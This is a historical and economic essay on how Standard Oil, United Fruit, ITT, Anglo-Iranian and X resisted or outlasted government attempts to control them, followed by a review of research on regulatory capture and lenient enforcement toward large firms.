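In 1889, Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, found the trust agreement in a fifty-cent book. He saw that the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, which the state had chartered, had let trustees in New York take it over. A congressman who confirmed the text for him said he admired Watson's courage but would not sue. Watson sued in May 1890, asking the Ohio Supreme Court to revoke the company's charter.

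Marcus Hanna, a Cleveland businessman with growing influence in the Republican Party, wrote to Watson to warn him against the suit. A newspaper reconstructed the letter years later from the memories of people who had seen it, so the wording of its most notorious line, that no man in public office "owes the public anything", may not be exact. Tarbell also prints Watson's reply, taken from the official files, in which he defends himself against the charge of attacking "organised capital" and says that he alone decided to sue.

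The company argued that it had never joined the trust, and that its shareholders had joined as private individuals dealing with their own property. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this defence in *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892). The trustees held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares, and every shareholder, officer and director had signed the trust agreement. The judges said that a corporation's separate existence was a useful fiction, which they would ignore when people used it to conceal what the corporation was doing. They declared the agreement void because its object was a virtual monopoly. They considered it irrelevant whether the trust had made oil cheaper, because it could raise the price later.

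The judges did not revoke the company's charter. Ohio law allowed five years to bring a suit for forfeiture, and the company had entered the agreement eight years before Watson sued. Watson argued that the time during which the agreement was secret should not count. The judges disagreed, and the company kept its charter partly because it had hidden the agreement so well. The judges did strip the company of its power to take part in the trust, because a separate twenty-year limit applied. The company could no longer pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote its shares.

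### The slow winding-up

Standard Oil did not openly defy the order. Within days the company's lawyer wrote to the chief justice promising to end the whole trust and asking for time, and the chief justice agreed not to interfere as long as the effort was honest. The trustees renamed themselves "liquidating trustees" and offered to exchange each certificate for a proportionate share of all twenty companies into which they had by then consolidated the business. Rockefeller exchanged his 256,854 of the 972,500 certificates. By November 1892 holders had turned in about half of the total, and then the exchange stopped. For more than three years, the trustees recorded 477,881 certificates outstanding every quarter.

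Small holders had little reason to exchange their trust certificates for company shares. As Tarbell explains in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of her history, it took 194½ certificates to get at least one whole share in every company, and fractions of a share paid no dividend. The certificates paid large dividends and turned out to be tax-free. In 1893 an Ohio county auditor tried to tax certificates he valued at $35,000. Tarbell reports that the owner won the case, *McDonald v. Haggerty*, because the trust was unlawful and its certificates were therefore void.

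In July 1896 the number of certificates outstanding fell to 477,880. George Rice, an independent refiner who had been fighting Standard for years, had insisted on converting a single share. He received 5,000/972,500 of a share in one company, 10,000/972,500 of a share in another, and similar fractions in the others. Rice took his evidence to Frank Monnett, Ohio's new attorney general, who began contempt proceedings against the company in November 1897. Over the next three months, holders exchanged 100,583 certificates.

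The order had not been enough without the threat of punishment. But even if every certificate had been exchanged for company shares, the same few men would have owned the same proportion of every company. As Dodd had told certificate holders in 1892, "Your interests will be the same as now."

### Monnett and the Archbold letters

Monnett demanded the company's books, but its secretary refused to produce them, saying they might incriminate him and the company under a new Ohio antitrust law. Monnett was already suing Standard and three sister companies under that law, which made the excuse more plausible. Witnesses confirmed that someone had burned sixteen boxes of records from the Cleveland office, though the company said these were not the books Monnett wanted. The judges split three to three on whether the company was in contempt, and it went unpunished.

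Monnett also charged that intermediaries had offered him a bribe to drop the cases. The Oklahoma State Register (1907) gives the offer as $400,000, with another $100,000 for the go-betweens, while The Augusta Daily Herald (1908) gives it as $500,000 for Monnett himself. The Register took its story from a speech by John Sheets, Monnett's successor. Sheets was campaigning against the Democratic candidate for governor of Oklahoma, who was one of the alleged go-betweens. Even the Register, a strongly partisan paper, conceded that a court inquiry had failed to connect Standard Oil with the offer. Someone may well have approached Monnett, but there is no good evidence that the company sent them.

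There is better evidence of political pressure. In a statement from Columbus that The Augusta Daily Herald reprinted, Monnett said that in January 1899 Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio, invited him to his house in Washington, produced copies of Monnett's petitions, explained that he was a lawyer for the company and asked for a delay. Monnett refused. At the next party convention he won only 87 of more than 400 votes for renomination, a defeat he blamed on Foraker, and he left office in January 1900. The cases ended soon afterwards. Monnett said that Sheets dismissed them, while Sheets said that the judges had dropped them on their own initiative after months of deadlock.

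In September 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst began reading out letters that employees had stolen from the office of John Archbold, who ran Standard Oil from day to day. In letters from 1900, Archbold sent Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio certificates of deposit for sums such as $15,000 and asked for his help against bills in the Ohio legislature. Foraker admitted taking fees but said they were for legal work. In another letter, Joseph Sibley, a former Pennsylvania congressman, told Archbold that he had warned President Theodore Roosevelt not to offend the company. The Augusta Daily Herald carried on one front page both Sibley's denial that he had ever written to Archbold and his statement that he had "no doubt" the letter was genuine.

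Senators could lawfully take private clients at the time, and the letters to Foraker do not record a vote exchanged for money. But the company had little need to bribe a senator it was already paying. Economists later studied such influence as regulatory capture. Publicity damaged Foraker more than any court did, and he left the Senate in 1909.

### New Jersey and Texas

While Monnett's antitrust suits were still pending, Standard Oil moved its legal home to New Jersey. From 1889 the state had rewritten its corporation law to let companies own shares in other companies, and it collected large fees from the businesses that came. In June 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, one of the twenty, raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its new shares for those held by the old trust's owners. As a holding company, one that exists mainly to own other companies, it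 now did what the trustees had done. Its managers kept the same New York address, and its refineries and pipelines stayed where they were. The annual report New Jersey required gave little more than the company's address, business, share capital and officers.

A state could still exclude a company chartered elsewhere. Texas expelled the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation that sold Standard's products. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the expulsion in *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. Texas* (1900), on the principle that a state may set whatever conditions it likes for outside corporations. The company dissolved, formed again in Missouri under the same name, swore that it belonged to no trust, and had a new Texas permit by the end of May 1900. An investigation in Missouri later revealed that Standard still owned most of its shares.

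Texas sued again in 1907, this time for daily penalties as well as expulsion. The penalties were $1,500 a day under one law and $50 a day under another, and totaled $1,623,900. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. Texas (No. 1)* (1909). The company then agreed to pay nearly $2 million in cash, including the amount that had accrued during the appeals, according to the news report *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. Denied a Re-Hearing*. Texas had little trouble collecting, because court-appointed receivers already controlled the company's property in the state. Keeping the business out was harder, because a new firm associated with Henry Clay Pierce, who had run Waters-Pierce, took over much of its Texas trade.

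### The federal cases

In August 1907 a federal judge in Chicago, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, fined the Standard Oil Company of Indiana $29.24 million for accepting illegal discounts from a railroad. It was the largest fine of the period, but it was never paid. Rockefeller had reportedly predicted that Landis would be dead long before anyone paid it. Landis had counted 1,462 carloads as separate offences and imposed the maximum of $20,000 for each. The Indiana company had a capital of only $1 million, but Landis was considering the wealth of its New Jersey parent.

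A federal appeals court reversed the fine in July 1908. It objected to counting each carload as a separate offense and to Landis's refusal to hear evidence that the company had not known the lawful rate. It also said that he could not base the fine on the wealth of a parent company that was not on trial. Unlike Ohio's judges in 1892, the court would not look through the corporate form. The company was acquitted at a retrial in 1909. A penalty large enough to deter a firm that usually escapes punishment also gives an appeals court more reason to intervene. In the inequality for profitable breach, raising L can therefore lower p.

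The federal government could sue monopolies under the Sherman Act from 1890, but it left Standard Oil alone for sixteen years. An 1895 Supreme Court decision made the act look useless against manufacturers. In 1904, however, the Court upheld the break-up of a railroad holding company, and by then Tarbell's articles had turned much of the public against Rockefeller. Roosevelt's administration sued in November 1906, even though Standard, according to Archbold's later testimony, had given $100,000 to Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. Archbold claimed that the lawsuit was revenge for the company's refusal to make a second contribution.

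A federal court in St. Louis ordered Standard Oil broken up in 1909, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911). The Court read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, which helped many later defendants, but it found Standard's conduct unreasonable. The parent company had six months to give up its subsidiaries.

### What the break-up did

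In December 1911 the New Jersey company distributed its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, leaving 34 separate companies. Each shareholder received a proportionate stake in each subsidiary, much as Dodd had arranged in 1892. Rockefeller, who held about a quarter of the parent, now also held about a quarter of each former subsidiary.

Shares in the successor companies rose sharply after the break-up. The biographer Ron Chernow records that between January and October 1912 shares in Standard Oil of New Jersey rose from $360 to $595, and those in Standard Oil of Indiana from $3,500 to $9,500. He estimates Rockefeller's fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Part of the rise came from growing demand for petrol as Americans bought cars. But the break-up also let investors see the individual companies' accounts for the first time, and some companies had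 been hiding large profits behind a tiny nominal capital.

Economic historians disagree about how much the break-up order increased competition. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from about 90% around 1880 to about 64% in 1911, as new oilfields opened and rivals such as Gulf and Texaco grew. The economist Robert Crandall has argued that the break-up therefore did little for consumers. At first the new companies mostly kept to their old sales territories. The Federal Trade Commission investigated petrol prices a few years later and blamed this on the companies' common shareholders.

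William Comanor and F. M. Scherer take a more favourable view of the break-up, based on what the successors did under separate managements. The best example is William Burton's process at Standard Oil of Indiana, which got much more petrol from each barrel of crude. Before the break-up, headquarters in New York had refused to pay for large-scale equipment. The independent Indiana board went ahead, and later licensed the process to other refiners. By the 1920s several of the successors were competing seriously. The order probably did increase competition, but this took a decade or more, and growth in the industry would have weakened Standard anyway.

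### How far moving protected the company

Standard Oil's move to New Jersey only partly explains how it outlasted Ohio's attempt to control it. Monnett's cases collapsed because the judges were divided and he lost his job, and Ohio could still have acted against its own Standard Oil company after 1899. The move did put the parent company out of every other state's reach. Ohio could punish a refiner in Ohio and Texas a seller in Texas, but only New Jersey could revoke the parent's charter, and it did not want to lose the fees. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, many companies chose Delaware instead. A promise not to leave, such as OpenAI's later undertaking to stay in California, prevents such a move only if someone can enforce it.

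The federal government could reach the parent company across state borders, but the Supreme Court did not rule against it until twenty-one years after the Sherman Act. In the early 1900s the owners were collecting dividends of about $45 million a year, and the decree did not make them return any of that money. The company also could not escape federal jurisdiction by moving, since most of its wells, pipelines and refineries were in the United States. A modern firm that could move its essential operations abroad would be harder to hold to the law, because no government has authority over nations the way the federal government has authority over states.

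### Whether the law bound the owners

Rockefeller and his partners obeyed the 1911 order on time, and it left them richer. K, the cost of performing in the inequality for profitable breach, had turned out to be negative. A firm in that position will perform even if p, the chance that a court can compel it, is zero, so the owners' obedience is weak evidence that the law bound them.

Standard Oil had fought the case for nearly five years and could not have been certain of the outcome. But Rockefeller does not seem to have been alarmed. By Chernow's account, he was playing golf with a priest when news of the ruling arrived, and he advised the priest to buy Standard Oil shares.

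The order took away the owners' power to run the whole business from one boardroom, which they had fought to keep. After 1911 the directors in New York could no longer veto Burton's equipment in Indiana. The government could have gone further and asked the court to make the largest shareholders sell most of their holdings, which would have taken away their control as well as convenience. They would have had far more reason to resist such an order, and their compliance would have been stronger evidence that the law could bind Standard Oil. The payment in Texas is also better evidence of this than compliance with the 1911 order, even though the sum was small by Standard Oil's standards. Waters-Pierce paid nearly $2 million and still lost its permit.

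## Companies against weaker governments, 1901–2024

Some twentieth-century American and British companies, like the East India Company before them, were stronger than their host states but weaker than their home states. Unlike the East India Company, they left governing to others and dealt with host states by contract. When a host state changed the terms, they could ask their home state for help.

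### United Fruit's concessions in Guatemala

The United Fruit Company, formed in the United States in 1899, grew bananas around the Caribbean and shipped them north in its own fleet. Hernández, in *Bananas, Ports, and Railroads*, collects historians' accounts of its contracts with Guatemala. Under the first, in 1901, the company carried the government's mail. The Guatemalan writer Alfonso Bauer Paiz, a former minister, pointed out that the government promised never to fine the company for late delivery and gave up supervising its dealings with local growers. A 1904 contract gave Minor Keith, one of the company's founders, the state's northern railway on condition that he extend it to the capital. He also received land along the track, and the government gave up any right to regulate wages or working conditions. By 1928 United Fruit's taxes supplied 0.4% of government revenue, compared with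 13% from coffee taxes.

United Fruit's most valuable promise to Guatemala was to build a port. Under a 1930 contract, the company received land near the Pacific coast and agreed to build a harbour there, which would have let other growers avoid the long rail journey to the Atlantic. In 1936 the dictator Jorge Ubico released it from this obligation and let it keep the land. His government received $50,000 and a $1 million loan. TIME's *Banana Road* describes an agreement in which United Fruit also promised to "protect" the railway company for twenty years against a new port on either coast. United Fruit acquired about 31% of the railway in the process.

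Historians disagree about whether Ubico could have insisted on the port. Kenneth Grieb argues that he had no choice, because coffee prices had collapsed in the Depression and United Fruit could move its plantations to another country. Paul Dosal replies that the company was in trouble too. A leaf disease was destroying its Atlantic plantations, so it badly needed the Pacific land, and an independent legislature might have held out for better terms. Either way, United Fruit did not have to break its contract, because it only had to persuade Ubico, who alone could cancel it.

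By 1944 the company was Guatemala's largest private landowner and employer. It controlled nearly all the railways and ran the main Atlantic port.

### Land reform and the value of the land

After a revolution removed Ubico in 1944, elected governments gave workers the right to organise. *Secret History* (Cullather 1999), a study first written for the CIA, describes how United Fruit responded. After a hurricane damaged its Pacific plantation at Tiquisate in 1951, the company suspended 4,000 workers without pay. Guatemalan courts ordered it to take them back. It ignored the order and told President Jacobo Arbenz that it would stop operating unless he exempted it from the labour code and guaranteed no wage increases for three years. The government could not easily enforce the order because the company ran the port.

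In June 1952 Arbenz issued a land-reform law, Decree 900. It took idle land from large estates and gave it to peasants in plots of 8 to 33 acres. Former owners received 25-year government bonds paying 3% interest. The government set compensation at the land's recorded tax value, which was very low for United Fruit. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the company had understated the land's value to avoid taxes.

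The table compares valuations of the 233,973 acres the government took at Tiquisate in 1953, as TIME reported them at the time.

| Valuation | Total | Per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala's offer, in bonds | $594,572 | $2.54 |
| Company's first, unofficial estimate | $11.5 million | about $49 |
| Claim presented by the US government | $15,854,849 | about $68 |

The claim for United Fruit's land was almost 27 times Guatemala's offer. Guillermo Toriello, Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, told American diplomats that the state had taken some of his own land too, and that the declared tax value was a fair price (Fisher, 1953, *Memorandum of Conversation*). His argument has some force, since the company had saved money for years by relying on the low figure. An owner who knows that the state may buy at the declared price has good reason to declare an honest one, but United Fruit declared its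 low figure when expropriation seemed unlikely.

The company also had legitimate complaints. If investors wanted 6% interest, a 25-year bond paying 3% was worth only about 62 cents on the dollar. When the Guatemalan Supreme Court ruled against the decree, Arbenz dismissed the justices, so the company had little chance of winning an appeal. In August 1953 the government ordered the expropriation of another 174,000 acres, on the Atlantic side.

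### The 1954 coup

United Fruit had been lobbying Washington since the late 1940s. It hired Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, who arranged for American reporters to visit Guatemala and write about communism there. The company also gave money and arms to Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled officer who wanted to overthrow the government. American diplomats were already helping the company in labour disputes, and one explained that if Guatemalans "handle an American company roughly it is our business".

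In June 1954 Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras with a small force that the CIA had armed and paid. The invasion went badly. Guatemala's army could have crushed it, but many officers disliked the land reform and feared that defeating the invaders would bring in American troops. They told Arbenz to resign, and he did on 27 June. Castillo Armas soon took power, cancelled the reform and restored many of United Fruit's privileges.

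Historians have long disagreed about how much United Fruit had to do with the 1954 coup in Guatemala. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer called the company's role decisive. They pointed to its publicity campaign and its ties with officials such as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, whose former law firm had worked for it. The historian Richard Immerman argued in the same year that Eisenhower's officials had mistaken Arbenz, a nationalist reformer, for a communist. Piero Gleijeses, who later interviewed Arbenz's widow and Guatemalan communists, found that Arbenz did sympathise with communism, although Moscow did not control him. The communist party's former leader told Gleijeses that the Americans would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

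The American records mostly support the view that fear of communism mattered more than the company's land. In the March 1953 conversation that Fisher recorded, an assistant secretary of state told Toriello that the expropriation was a "subsidiary" problem that could be settled once Guatemala had dealt with communist infiltration. In his memoir, *Mandate for Change*, Eisenhower called the compensation "woefully inadequate" but accepted that taking land did not prove a government communist. Officials writing for the record had reason to play down a private company's interests, and United Fruit has never opened its archives.

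In November 1953 Costa Rica's government published a bill that would let it expropriate property with little right of appeal. The American ambassador, Hill (1953), reported that the foreign minister admitted the bill was meant to put pressure on United Fruit. The next year the company agreed to pay the state a much larger share of its profits. The United States did not overthrow Costa Rica's president, José Figueres, who was a firm anti-communist. United Fruit probably helped persuade Washington that Guatemala was dangerous, but it could not get a coup whenever a government threatened its land.

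### The antitrust suit against United Fruit

On 2 July 1954, five days after Arbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. The department's lawyers had wanted to sue earlier, but the State Department had objected that a case would weaken the company while the United States needed it in Guatemala. Cullather dates that objection to May 1951, although the memorandum he cites is from May 1953. He suggests that the US government may have been using the company at least as much as the company was using the government.

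United Fruit settled in February 1958, just before trial, without admitting anything. It accepted a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides agree to. TIME's *Banana Split* reports that the company had to set up a competitor able to import nine million stems of bananas a year, about 35% of its own imports, and give up its shares in the Central American railway. It had until 1966 to propose a plan and another four years to carry it out. Its shares rose from 39⅝ to 43 after the announcement, and its president said the decree did not materially affect its foreign operations.

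United Fruit sold its Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte, another American firm, in December 1972. The U.S. antitrust decree affected United Fruit more than Guatemala's courts had, but it protected competition in the American banana market. The *Modified Final Judgment*, issued in 1978 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, stated that it gave no new rights to anyone except the United States, so a Guatemalan grower or official could not have used it to bring a complaint against the company.

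### ITT in Chile

The International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT), an American conglomerate, owned 70% of Chile's telephone company. It expected to lose this business if the socialist Salvador Allende won the September 1970 presidential election. A US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated what followed. Its staff report, *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), is based on CIA files and testimony.

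Before the election, ITT offered the CIA money to support Allende's conservative opponent, Jorge Alessandri. The CIA refused to handle the money but advised the company on how to pay Alessandri's campaign secretly, and ITT gave at least $350,000. Other American businesses together gave about the same amount. Allende won the most votes but not a majority, so Chile's Congress had to choose the president. John McCone, an ITT director and former head of the CIA, then offered the US government up to $1 million for a plan to stop Allende. The government did not take the money. A few weeks later, a CIA official asked ITT to help damage Chile's economy by slowing credit and deliveries, but the company refused because it thought the plan would not work.

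President Nixon had by then ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office. The attempt failed, and in 1971 Allende's government took over the management of the telephone company. The CIA spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile between the 1970 election and the military coup of September 1973. The committee found no hard evidence that the United States had directly assisted the coup. In 1974 the new military government agreed to pay ITT about $125 million for its shares. As in Guatemala, the company encouraged a policy that its home state had its own reasons to pursue.

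### Why Iran's oil concession was not a treaty

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, held a 1933 concession in which Iran had promised to submit disputes to arbitration and not to cancel the company's rights by legislation. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and refused to arbitrate. Britain, which owned a majority of the company's shares, tried to enforce the contract by taking the case to the International Court of Justice.

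That court hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. Iran had accepted that authority only for disputes about treaties it entered into after 1932. Britain therefore had to show that the 1933 concession was a treaty as well as a contract. Its lawyers pointed out that the League of Nations had mediated a dispute between the two governments, and that this mediation had led to the concession.

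In July 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected, by nine votes to five, Britain's argument that Iran's concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. The British judge voted with the majority. Britain had not signed the concession, which regulated dealings between Iran and the company, so neither government could hold the other to its terms. The court therefore had no jurisdiction and never decided whether Iran had broken its promise to the company.

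By the same reasoning, a host state that wants to enforce a company's promise cannot sue the company in the International Court of Justice, and the company's home state does not become responsible for the promise. Many later investment treaties let companies take host states to arbitration, but few let a host state start a case against a company.

Britain also organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and the major companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers, joined it. In August 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A group of Western companies took over running the oil industry in 1954, and Anglo-Iranian received a 40% share.

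### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon thought that host states usually gained bargaining power over companies as time passed. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a company gets generous terms before it invests and loses its power to bargain once it has built something it cannot move.

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 20 a year after running costs. An investor who wants a return of 10% will build it only if taxes are no more than 10 a year. Once the mine is open, the 100 has been spent. If the company cannot sell the mine or move the equipment, it earns more by staying and paying a tax of 19 than by leaving. The government can therefore nearly double the tax, although future investors may stay away.

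Many governments went further and took the property. A United Nations report counted 875 takeovers of foreign businesses in 62 countries between 1960 and mid-1974. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin, using a different definition, counted 511 acts of forced sale or seizure in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975 and then fell quickly. Most governments targeted particular firms or industries, often mining and oil, and left other foreign investors alone.

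Home states did not reverse most of these takeovers. Mexico seized American oil companies' property in 1938, and the United States accepted compensation that Mexico finished paying in 1947. After Fidel Castro came to power, Cuba took nearly all American property on the island and paid nothing. The CIA brought back members of its Guatemala team to plan an invasion of Cuba, which failed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. A US commission valued United Fruit's Cuban losses at $87.4 million plus interest, and The Washington Times (2006) reported that Chiquita, the company's successor, still hoped to recover some of the money.

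### Brazil's suspension of X

X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, had few assets in Brazil that the government could seize. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, calling the orders censorship, and closed its Brazilian office in August. When it failed to name a legal representative in the country, as Brazilian law required, Moraes told internet providers to cut off access to X from 30 August, and a panel of the court upheld his decision.

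Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to cover X's fines. Critics objected that Starlink was a separate company with different shareholders. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and some moved to competitors such as Bluesky and Threads. By early October X had blocked the disputed user accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes restored access to X on 8 October.

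The US government did little for X at the time. In July 2025 a new administration imposed sanctions on Moraes and a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods. It did so mainly because of the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but also because of Moraes's orders to American social media companies. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025.

### What decided the outcomes

Host states could seize a company's fixed assets, but this leverage did not decide who won a dispute. United Fruit had plantations it could not move in Guatemala, Costa Rica and Cuba, with very different results. Guatemala's government fell in a coup that its own army accepted, while Costa Rica improved its terms because the United States did not want to remove its government. A home state's backing could outweigh all the leverage that Vernon described, and that backing depended much more on the home state's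 foreign policy than on the merits of the company's claim.

A host state also had to manage without the company for long enough to win. Guatemala once tried to sell bananas to the Soviet Union, but Cullather reports that the deal collapsed because Guatemala could not arrange shipping without United Fruit. Iran similarly struggled to get tankers. Cuba held out partly because the Soviet Union bought its sugar and supplied it with oil.

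X had no plantations or ships that Brazil needed. Moraes could cut off its users and advertising income, and Brazilians had other places to post. Seizing a company's local property, as some people propose for AI developers, would achieve less against a service that runs on computers and expertise abroad. Cutting off access is then the stronger threat, but only if the country can do without the service. Brazil went without X for 39 days, but it could not have gone that long without a foreign system that ran its hospitals or payments.

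## Regulatory capture and leniency toward large firms, 1971–2026

Brazil's judges were able and willing to cut off X, but other governments have enough power over a company and do not use it. Many laws let only an agency or a prosecutor start a case. If those officials do not file a complaint, the law goes unenforced even though the courts are available to hear the case.

### Stigler's argument

In 1971, George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists of the 1960s had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but economists soon associated the idea with him.

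Stigler began with the power to coerce, the one thing a state has and a company lacks. An industry can ask the state for cash, or for something only coercion provides, such as a ban on new competitors, limits on a rival product or a legally fixed price. Cash is less attractive because new firms will enter the industry to get a share of it. American oil refiners had import quotas instead. By Stigler's figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year but were worth only as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash.

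The $5 billion came to about $25 a year for each American. Anyone who fought the quotas would have spent far more than that in time and money, and would have saved the same $25 if somebody else had done the work. The refiners were few and had enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a large, scattered public.

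Elected politicians have reason to side with the producers. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries will find all ten trying to replace him. The voters whom those favours would hurt are unlikely to save him, because each favour costs them little and they do not follow most legislative votes. An industry that receives a favour gives the party votes and resources in return, including campaign contributions and help with fund-raising. Stigler suspected that industries also rewarded legislators by sending business to their private law firms, much as Standard Oil had paid Senator Foraker.

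Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short. He also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. Both predictions held across the 48 states. Those two factors and road quality together accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and architects, gave results that he called "not robust". A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

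### How companies influence officials

Stigler mostly explained rules that industries want, but a company trying to escape a commitment wants officials to do less. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires.

Campaign money influences regulators through legislators, who set agencies' budgets and can summon their heads to hearings. A company may not even have to spend money to have this influence. In their 2003 paper *Capture by Threat*, Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella used a model to show that an official who wants to serve the public may give in because he expects the industry to retaliate.

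Jobs after office are a second channel of capture. In January 2011 Meredith Baker, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, voted to let the cable company Comcast take over NBC Universal. Four months later she announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast. Nobody showed that the prospect of a job had influenced her vote, and such influence is usually hard to prove.

Regulators also depend on companies for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner as safe. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2026 review essay on AI and international law, describes a similar imbalance in legal expertise, calling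 government lawyers in antitrust and intellectual property cases against technology companies "hopelessly outgunned".

Regulatory capture is hardest to detect when it works through a shared outlook. Officials who work alongside people from an industry, and perhaps admire them, can come to see its problems as the industry does, and may still sincerely believe they are serving the public. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture.

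### Proving capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too readily. Almost any regulation makes some company better off, so finding a winner proves little. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
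3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Richard Olney's 1892 letter about American railroad regulation, which scholars have long quoted as proof of regulatory capture, contains only a prediction by an interested observer. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised railroads. He expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is not evidence of what the commission went on to do, or of what the railroads did to influence it.

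Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the nearest thing to a proven case of regulatory capture. The board controlled routes and fares between American states, and Stigler noted that it had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged much less, so the harm to passengers could be measured. But Carpenter and Moss still call proof of the industry's role "elusive".

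A more recent case in Ohio does pass. In 2019 the state legislature made electricity customers pay about $1.3 billion in subsidies, mostly to two nuclear plants belonging to a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House in return for the law, and $4.3 million to the man about to become the state's chief utility regulator so that he would use his office to further its interests. The cost to customers meets the first requirement, the law the second, and the company's admission the third.

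Few cases will be this clear, because most lobbying is legal and produces no confession, so the test will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this, since they think false accusations are the more common mistake. They also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation.

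### Lobbying and enforcement in the data

Statistical studies can show whether politically active companies get gentler treatment on average, though they cannot prove capture in a particular case. Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011), compared large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004 with the companies' lobbying expenses. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer than those that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to catch them. Fraudulent companies also spent 29% more on lobbying during the fraud than at other times. Lobbying companies tend to be large, with complicated accounts, which may explain part of the delay. The sample also excludes undetected frauds.

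In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), Thomas Lambert found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against American commercial and savings banks that lobbied. Because banks in trouble might lobby more, he also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a bank lobbies but should not otherwise affect how regulators treat it, and the result held. The lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than the others, so good management probably doesn't explain the leniency.

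In the inequality for profitable breach, an effect of this size raises the penalty needed to deter a firm. If performing costs 100, breach does not damage the firm's reputation and the chance of enforcement is 0.5, a penalty of 100 is enough. If lobbying cuts that chance by 44.7%, to about 0.28, the penalty has to be about 262.

The evidence on jobs after office is more reassuring. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers involved in 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who left for law firms that defend such cases had generally been more aggressive than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had gone easy on defendants to win jobs. Perhaps they hoped that winning cases would impress future employers. The researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers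 based in Washington.

### HSBC and the cost of prosecution

Prosecutors may spare a company because they fear a conviction would harm others. In December 2012 HSBC, a London-based bank with assets of about $2.7 trillion, admitted that its controls had failed to stop at least $881 million of drug money, some of it from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, from passing through its American subsidiary. The bank had also moved money for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions. It agreed to pay $1.92 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. The Justice Department filed criminal charges but suspended them for five years on condition that the bank reform under an outside monitor.

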